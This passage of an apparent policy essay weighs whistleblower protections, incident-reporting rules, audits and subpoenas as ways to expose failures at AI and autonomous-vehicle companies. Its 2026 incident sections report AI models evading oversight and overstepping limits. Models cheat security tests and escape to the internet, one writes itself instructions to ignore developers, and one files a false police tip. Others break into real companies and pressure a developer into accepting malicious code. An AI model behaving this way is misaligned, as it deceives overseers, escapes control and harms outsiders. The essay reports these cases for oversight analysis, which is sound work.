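They also gained a rule of evidence. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The rule would help someone in her position only if the law covered her kind of complaint.

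The $10,000 fine for retaliation is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53. An employee's own lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

### Europe's channel

The *EU AI Act* applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the Act also requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". An engineer who sees her company ignore a serious danger may therefore be able to report a breach of the law, even if the danger is new.

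However, the duties for many high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, after a delay described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, neglecting those duties is not a breach that a worker can report, although other laws may apply.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. An insider can send documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three members of staff receive all the reports and need the source's consent to pass on identifying information. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and report back within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI praised the channel's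 policies but had advised on them, so its praise was not independent. It also said that nobody had yet seen how well the office would enforce the law.

An engineer in California can use the tool but gets no European protection against retaliation, because the Directive covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so many of the best-informed insiders would have to rely on anonymity.

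### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly, and will let the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sue companies that break it. In September 2026, three and a half months before the Act was due to take effect, James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an anonymous portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's general labour law already protects staff who warn of serious dangers, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that these can include significant harm to even one person. A warning about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself could therefore be protected in New York, even though the harm would fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

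The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply something close to New York's standard nationwide. It would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. It would also cover security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if she had no final decision after 180 days. Employers could not make her sign away these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

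The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could therefore argue that an employee lost her protection by copying files she had no right to open, even if she gave them to a regulator. The bill also does not protect disclosures to journalists.

Senators introduced the bill in May 2025 and sent it to a committee. The committee had taken no recorded action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January would have to be reintroduced.

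Another federal proposal could weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, so its effect on staff would depend on which parts of SB 53 survived. The National Whistleblower Center (2025) and others had already warned in a letter to Congress that eliminating state AI laws would "strip away critical protections".

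### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

They asked companies to do four things:

1. Stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism by withholding shares or other earned benefits.
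2. Create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories have come closest to success on contracts. OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism from its standard exit papers shortly before the letter, and in October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns. SB 53 goes further by barring employers from enforcing any contract that stops staff from reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. However,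 it protects reports to officials and managers, not criticism in a newspaper.

Progress on anonymous reporting is mixed. Large developers in California must now have an anonymous internal channel, and the EU's tool lets staff report anonymously to a regulator. None of the laws in the table requires a company to connect its staff with an independent expert organisation. Anonymity inside a company is also not "verifiable". The Institute for Law & AI thinks that companies could probably identify many of the people who use their channels, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

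Whether AI staff can discuss risks publicly still depends largely on their company's policy. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law protects American AI staff who publish confidential information. The EU Directive protects publication in some cases, for example if officials fail to act on a report in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

Companies can reasonably object that if staff may publish confidential information when other channels fail, someone has to decide when those channels have failed. An employee may believe they have failed simply because the company investigated her concern and disagreed with her. She could then publish material that the company had good reason to keep secret. The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" accepts part of this objection. It says that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and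 should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but it doesn't say who would judge whether a process is adequate.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning rather than the channel a worker uses. This would protect someone who innocently approached the wrong office, which seems fair. The argument is less convincing when the warning includes dangerous details, because a regulator can read those without making them public.

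### Company reporting lines and outside advice

A company can fix a problem faster than any regulator if the right person hears about it. OpenAI responded to the 2024 letter by pointing to existing ways for staff to raise concerns, including a tip line. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the executive responsible for the policy.

SB 53 has since made some of this compulsory for large developers. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and give their boards a quarterly summary of reports and responses. In theory, this prevents a manager from suppressing a complaint. But the law does not specify who should run the reporting channel. If the company's lawyers run it, an employee may hesitate to use it because they represent the company, not her.

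The law also sets a higher standard for protection against retaliation than for using the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but she is protected only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Suppose she misunderstands a test result and honestly reports a danger that doesn't exist. If the company works out who she is and dismisses her, it could argue that she wasn't protected because her mistake was unreasonable.

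No frontier AI company appears to have published how many reports its whistleblowing line receives, how many it upholds or how long it takes to answer them. Boards of large developers should now have some of this information, but outsiders can't tell an effective line from one that staff are afraid to use.

Employees who don't trust their company may still be unsure whether their concern is serious. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them clarify a concern anonymously before deciding what to do. AIWI can also put them in touch with lawyers, who may be most useful before an employee first complains internally, since what she has signed and whom she tells first can affect whether the law protects her.

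AIWI also surveyed staff at frontier companies about reporting channels. One respondent wanted a channel that would make it certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". The published comments help explain why insiders hesitate, but they don't show how many feel the same way. AIWI doesn't publish how many people use its services either, so outsiders can't tell whether the services have prevented a leak or led to a report that would not otherwise have been made.

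### Do rewards bring better reports?

The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, offers similar shares. In fiscal 2025, whistleblowers helped the government recover $5.3 billion under the Act, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2026). Grassley strengthened the Act in 1986 and has an interest in its success. The total also doesn't show how much the government would have recovered without paying anyone.

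Better evidence comes from comparing places where the rewards differed. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares US courts that differed in how generously they treated whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement. If rewards had mainly attracted people with weak cases, that share should have fallen. This fits what Dyck and colleagues found about rewards in health care.

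In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee tested whether the securities regulator's own award programme reduced fraud. They compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that had already faced similar rewards under state laws. Accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies, which is evidence of deterrence. Deterrence may matter more than the number of tips, but researchers can only estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

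Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) found in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* that enforcement cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. The whistleblowers may have caused this by providing good evidence, or people may be more willing to come forward when the misconduct is serious. The study covered employee whistleblowers in general, so it does not isolate the effect of rewards.

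In 2014, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told Parliament they had found no evidence that rewarding whistleblowers would bring more or better disclosures. The later American studies weaken that conclusion for fraud. They don't address another objection, that a large reward could tempt an employee to let a problem grow before reporting it, or give the company's lawyers a reason to attack her motives.

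Rewards would be harder to use for AI safety, because they are paid out of penalties. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. AIWI estimates that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. European penalties can be much larger, up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for most breaches. If a company with a turnover of €10 billion paid the maximum, a 10% share would be worth €30 million, but the AI Office offers no rewards. And if a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, there is no penalty to share. A government that wanted to reward warnings about such dangers would need a separate fund and someone to judge which warnings deserved payment.

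### After the report arrives

A protected report can be less useful than a leak if it goes to an office that can't act on it. Under SB 53, warnings about catastrophic risks go to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Either office might therefore agree with a report but be unable to order the company to change anything.

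The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can inspect companies and, according to PPC Land, impose fines as well as periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But it still needs people who can judge whether a technical warning is right. If an engineer reported that a model hides its reasoning during tests, an official would have to know which logs to request, whether the tests were realistic and how the company might explain the result. A regulator with that knowledge could do better than most reporters, because it could demand the pages the engineer couldn't copy.

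Confidentiality protects the source and keeps dangerous details secret, but it can also leave the public unaware of a fault while officials investigate. Parents could stop their children from using Meta's chatbots once Reuters had published the company's rules. If an employee had sent the same pages to a regulator instead, the parents might have learned nothing for months. If the regulator had then closed the case without explanation, nobody outside could have checked its decision.

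Public attention also puts pressure on companies, and an official report cannot guarantee that pressure. OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' shares within a week of Piper's first article, without an order from any regulator. A regulator that published its findings quickly would probably reduce the need for leaks.

Protected whistleblowing and leaks both depend on someone coming forward. Better laws would not have helped Epic's staff report missed sepsis cases they had not noticed. A law also cannot make an employee anonymous if she belongs to a team of six and has already argued about the same problem in meetings. A source who reports to an official may also leak documents. Lukasz Krupski had already gone to NHTSA when he gave Tesla's files to Handelsblatt.

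## Can reporting duties, audits and subpoenas replace leaks?

Tesla must report certain crashes to NHTSA, the agency Krupski chose to contact. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or helping its driver. Because this duty falls on the company, it doesn't depend on an employee being willing to risk their job.

### Crash reports

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist being hit. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out crashes in which the software switched itself off just before impact. Companies that run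 driverless cars must also report many minor collisions and any crash in which a vehicle had to be towed.

The company must report a serious crash within five days of receiving notice of it. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, and the company can't wait until it has verified the facts. But if nobody tells the company about a crash and the car sends no signal, the company doesn't have to report it. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

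The 2025 version is looser than the one it replaced, which gave companies one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a pedestrian. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after particularly noteworthy crashes. Companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA estimates in the same document that reporting will take companies about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,300. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objected that the new version dropped some reports and did not meaningfully address companies' failure to report crashes.

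Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, which may be the most damaging change. If a company sends nothing in March, it may have had no crashes or it may have missed some. Under the old rule, a company that had missed some would have made a false statement by confirming that it had nothing to report.

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are the items readers most need to understand why a car crashed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert,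 2026) counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected with the software. That total is a record, but it isn't a crash rate, and having the system on doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

NHTSA can read what Tesla redacts, so the order gives officials far more evidence than it gives the public. In some reports, companies have misidentified driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the data.

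### Incident reports for other AI systems

California and the European Union have written reporting rules for AI in general, which has no event as easy to define as a crash.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Five days for serious crashes | NHTSA | Most of the report |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services. In an emergency, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
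| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, ten for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office | No general duty to publish |

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." These include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. When nobody is hurt, a developer has to report an incident only if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

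The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a hiring algorithm could therefore qualify even if no one was injured.

However, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The incident rule is in a different chapter but applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Internal use is less clearly covered than public use. OpenAI applies its framework for both laws to models it has released, but only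 "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

Few of the best-known AI leaks contained anything that these rules would have required a company to report. Nobody knows of a patient harmed by Watson's advice on bevacizumab, and Meta's chatbot rules were a policy rather than an event. If the crash order had existed in 2018, Uber would have had to report some of the collisions in Robbie Miller's email, but not his complaint that operators kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. Reporting rules mostly apply after harm, while an internal document can contain a warning about harm that hasn't happened yet.

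### What AI companies reported in 2026

Frontier companies disclosed a great deal about their own failures in 2026, mostly without a law that clearly required it, but their reports depended on what staff had noticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that OpenAI's models used a secret message board throughout May and June to share ideas for cheating on security tests, and eventually got onto the internet. Staff spotted the escape and cleaned up, but the models broke out again two days later. OpenAI learned of the second escape only when Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked by unknown AI models.

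That breach prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents (Fortune, 2026). But the search had missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, the outside testing organisation, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The July omission was apparently an honest mistake, but readers of the first announcement could not tell that the list was incomplete.

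On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, staff had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the police tip form to say that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts, buying things or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

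Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police heard about it on 7 October, or on 8 October by Anthropic's account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict reporting deadline that started at discovery would have saved about a week at most. Even so, the public read about the tip less than three months after Claude sent it, while leaks about AI have typically taken years.

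The police also found the tip in their records and confirmed that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's other examples are harder to check because it named none of the organisations involved. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that they had asked not to be named. It gave less detail than usual for the same reasons, but it notified each government agency and briefed the White House.

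OpenAI disclosed six further incidents on 16 September, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that one unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI also promised to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer, so the public may wait longest to learn of incidents that affect outsiders.

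Four days later OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI now trains such models offline, stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). These claims are specific enough for an auditor to test, by comparing the dates with the data centres' job logs and by ordering a halt and timing it. The public can't test them, because ChatGPT keeps working when training stops.

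### What a company can leave out

A company that reports voluntarily also decides what counts as an incident. In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise involving a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular, the firm running the test, said the AI companies concerned had heard about the problem by late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had found out about them.

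Google contacted the three companies whose websites Gemini had broken into, but did not otherwise disclose the incidents. It said this was because it considered them cases of "mistaken identity" and not "misalignment", which means a model pursuing something its developers did not intend, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Google may be right about Gemini's intentions, but the companies had suffered a break-in either way. A legal definition based on what happened to the victim would have left Google less room to decide whether to disclose the incidents.

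The companies' accounts also mainly cover what their models did. They include much less about what people did, such as whether an engineer had asked for better monitoring and who turned her down. A company can describe a model's behaviour in great detail, and even publish the transcript, without revealing a manager's mistake. Leaked documents are often most useful for exposing such mistakes.

### Europe's yearly audits

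An auditor can look for information a company would prefer not to disclose. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. Whatever the opinion, the platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

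The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result and barring firms that have recently sold the platform related services. These rules are probably not enough, because an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a stronger remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Judging a recommendation algorithm is harder than measuring emissions, but the auditor's incentives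 are much the same.

The European audits have also been slow. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the first audits became public in November 2024. In July 2024, the European Commission had already told X that, in its preliminary view, the company was breaking the law by misleading users with its blue tick about who had been verified, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. The Commission had opened that investigation before any audit was due, so it did not need one to find the problems. It fined X €120 million for the three breaches in December 2025.

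The Act also entitles researchers who study risks to the public to data that is already publicly accessible on a large platform. X breached this rule because its terms banned them from collecting the data automatically. Since October 2025, researchers can also apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. Such data might have allowed them to show that Facebook's points system favoured angry posts. It would not normally include Zuckerberg's reasons for limiting the fix, because researchers apply for data about risks, not executives' correspondence.

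### Who tests frontier models?

SB 53 does not require an outside audit of frontier models, so most outside testing depends on what terms the developer will accept, and these vary widely.

As a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute can design its own tests and run them with public money, but it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. In 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in one case the model created online profiles to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code, but the developer did not accept it.

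The institute was partly to blame because it had deliberately left internet access on, its normal practice at the time. It still published the results in August. Anthropic later published its own analysis alongside an independent report, so readers did not have to rely on the developer's account alone.

Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate the company. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI had six days, and OpenAI could redact their findings. METR has previously refused payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. METR's request for records helped expose the fourth incident before the investigation was fully under way. But Anthropic agreed to the investigation voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could decline.

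Irregular is closer to an ordinary contractor. Developers use it to run security tests, and it said that the same security issues on its side led to Gemini's break-ins and similar incidents at other AI companies. It told the developers, but the public did not learn of Gemini's break-ins until the Wall Street Journal reported them. A contractor that publishes a client's failures may lose the client, and Irregular would also have been disclosing its own failures.

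None of these testers could demand a chief executive's emails. Even METR's wide access was for investigating how models behaved, not whether managers had ignored a warning.

### What subpoenas and discovery can reach

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence, and a court can punish someone who disobeys it. Discovery lets each side in a lawsuit ask for every relevant message on a subject and question witnesses under oath. The lawyers don't have to agree on the topics with the company first, as auditors usually do. If the company objects, a judge decides.

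In March 2026, a judge in the lawsuit over the nH Predict algorithm ordered UnitedHealth to hand over the names of the people on its "AI review board", the identities of all employees who had issued Medicare denials, and documents on how naviHealth trained and assessed staff who used the algorithm (Herman, 2026). An auditor checking the algorithm's accuracy would have had little reason to request most of this.

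Private plaintiffs usually can't start by demanding a company's internal documents. A US federal judge can dismiss a complaint that does not describe a plausible breach of the law, often before discovery begins, so plaintiffs need some evidence of wrongdoing before they can force a company to produce more. Government agencies have more freedom. In 1950 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the salt industry, that an agency with the power to investigate may do so just to check that a company is obeying the law. An agency's main difficulty is choosing which of thousands of companies to investigate and working out what to ask for.

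Reading the documents investigators obtain also takes a lot of time. The Senate inquiry into Medicare insurers collected more than 280,000 pages. At one minute a page, a single reader would need about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A small agency could easily obtain the crucial memo without noticing it.

Discovery is also slow and often secret. The patients' families sued UnitedHealth 28 months before the March order. Judges commonly issue protective orders, which require the other side to keep the documents a company hands over confidential. The public then sees a document only if someone uses it in court or persuades a judge to unseal it. A settlement can end the case before that happens. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, who had died in a crash while using Autopilot. Federal investigators had already published their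 findings on the crash, but because of the settlement, no jury heard the family's evidence against Tesla.

Congress can publish what it collects, as the Senate staff did, but it doesn't always use its full powers. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, shows that the two senators wrote to the same three insurers in the summer of 2026. They asked how often the insurers had told nursing home patients that their coverage was ending, how long those patients had stayed, and how many had won an appeal only to receive another notice. Unlike the earlier official data, those figures would cover shortened stays. But the senators asked without a subpoena, so the insurers could refuse.

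### Knowing what to ask for

Investigators often know what to demand because of a leak or an insider's account. Blumenthal's office acknowledges that the original Senate inquiry followed reports that insurers were using AI to limit care. Herman, who wrote STAT's stories on nH Predict with Casey Ross, says the families' lawsuit also grew out of their reporting. He has an interest in saying so, but the complaint relies heavily on the stories. A lawyer who knows that naviHealth set a 1% target can ask for every document about that target instead of requesting "all records on quality", which may produce thousands of irrelevant pages.

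Leaks aren't the only source of such clues. New Mexico began with decoy accounts, and Hugging Face detected its own break-in. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). An outsider had petitioned the agency and supplied three links to videos. The agency will decide whether the allegation deserves a full investigation.

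All of these clues were visible from outside, but naviHealth's performance targets and Meta's chatbot rulebook were not. If leaks stopped, investigators would still find the speeding cars, but they would have much more trouble discovering what managers had written down.

Regulators could inspect companies without waiting for a clue. NHTSA came close to this with the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel or pedals. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the car in Austin, the agency opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency relied on public information and did not need a crash or a leak. Tesla answered 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contained no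 information. The agency may have learned a great deal, but outsiders can't judge whether its questions were good or Tesla's answers adequate.

The Cybercab was an obvious choice because it was so unusual. Random inspections would also reach companies that nobody is watching. An inspector could pick AI systems at random and demand the same records each time, such as test results, complaints, staff targets and proposals for fixes that managers had rejected. US law probably allows this. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry, but that they can get one without specific evidence of wrongdoing if they show that they chose the business under a neutral plan.

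Random inspections deter misconduct only if the penalties are large or the inspections frequent. Suppose a company saves $5 million by ignoring a fault, inspectors visit it one year in 20, and they find the fault half the time. The chance of detection in a given year is 2.5%, so the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make ignoring the fault unprofitable on average. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. With an inspection every other year, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. Bad publicity would also deter the company, but only if the inspector published the findings.

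An inspector also needs records to inspect, and a company that expects inspections may write less down. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring companies to measure particular things and keep the results. They could require an insurer, for example, to record how often its reviewers depart from an algorithm's prediction, and a maker of virtual reality headsets to record how many children report abuse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* endorses part of this idea, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But a company that writes these documents itself can still leave out an engineer's objection, so the duty would also have to cover the underlying tests and messages.

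How long companies keep records also matters. In the summer of 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the escapes, but by then the models had been misbehaving for months. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted versions of safety documents for five years. The EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Documents about AI have taken more than two years on average to leak, so a company could lawfully delete its logs long before anyone knows to ask for them.
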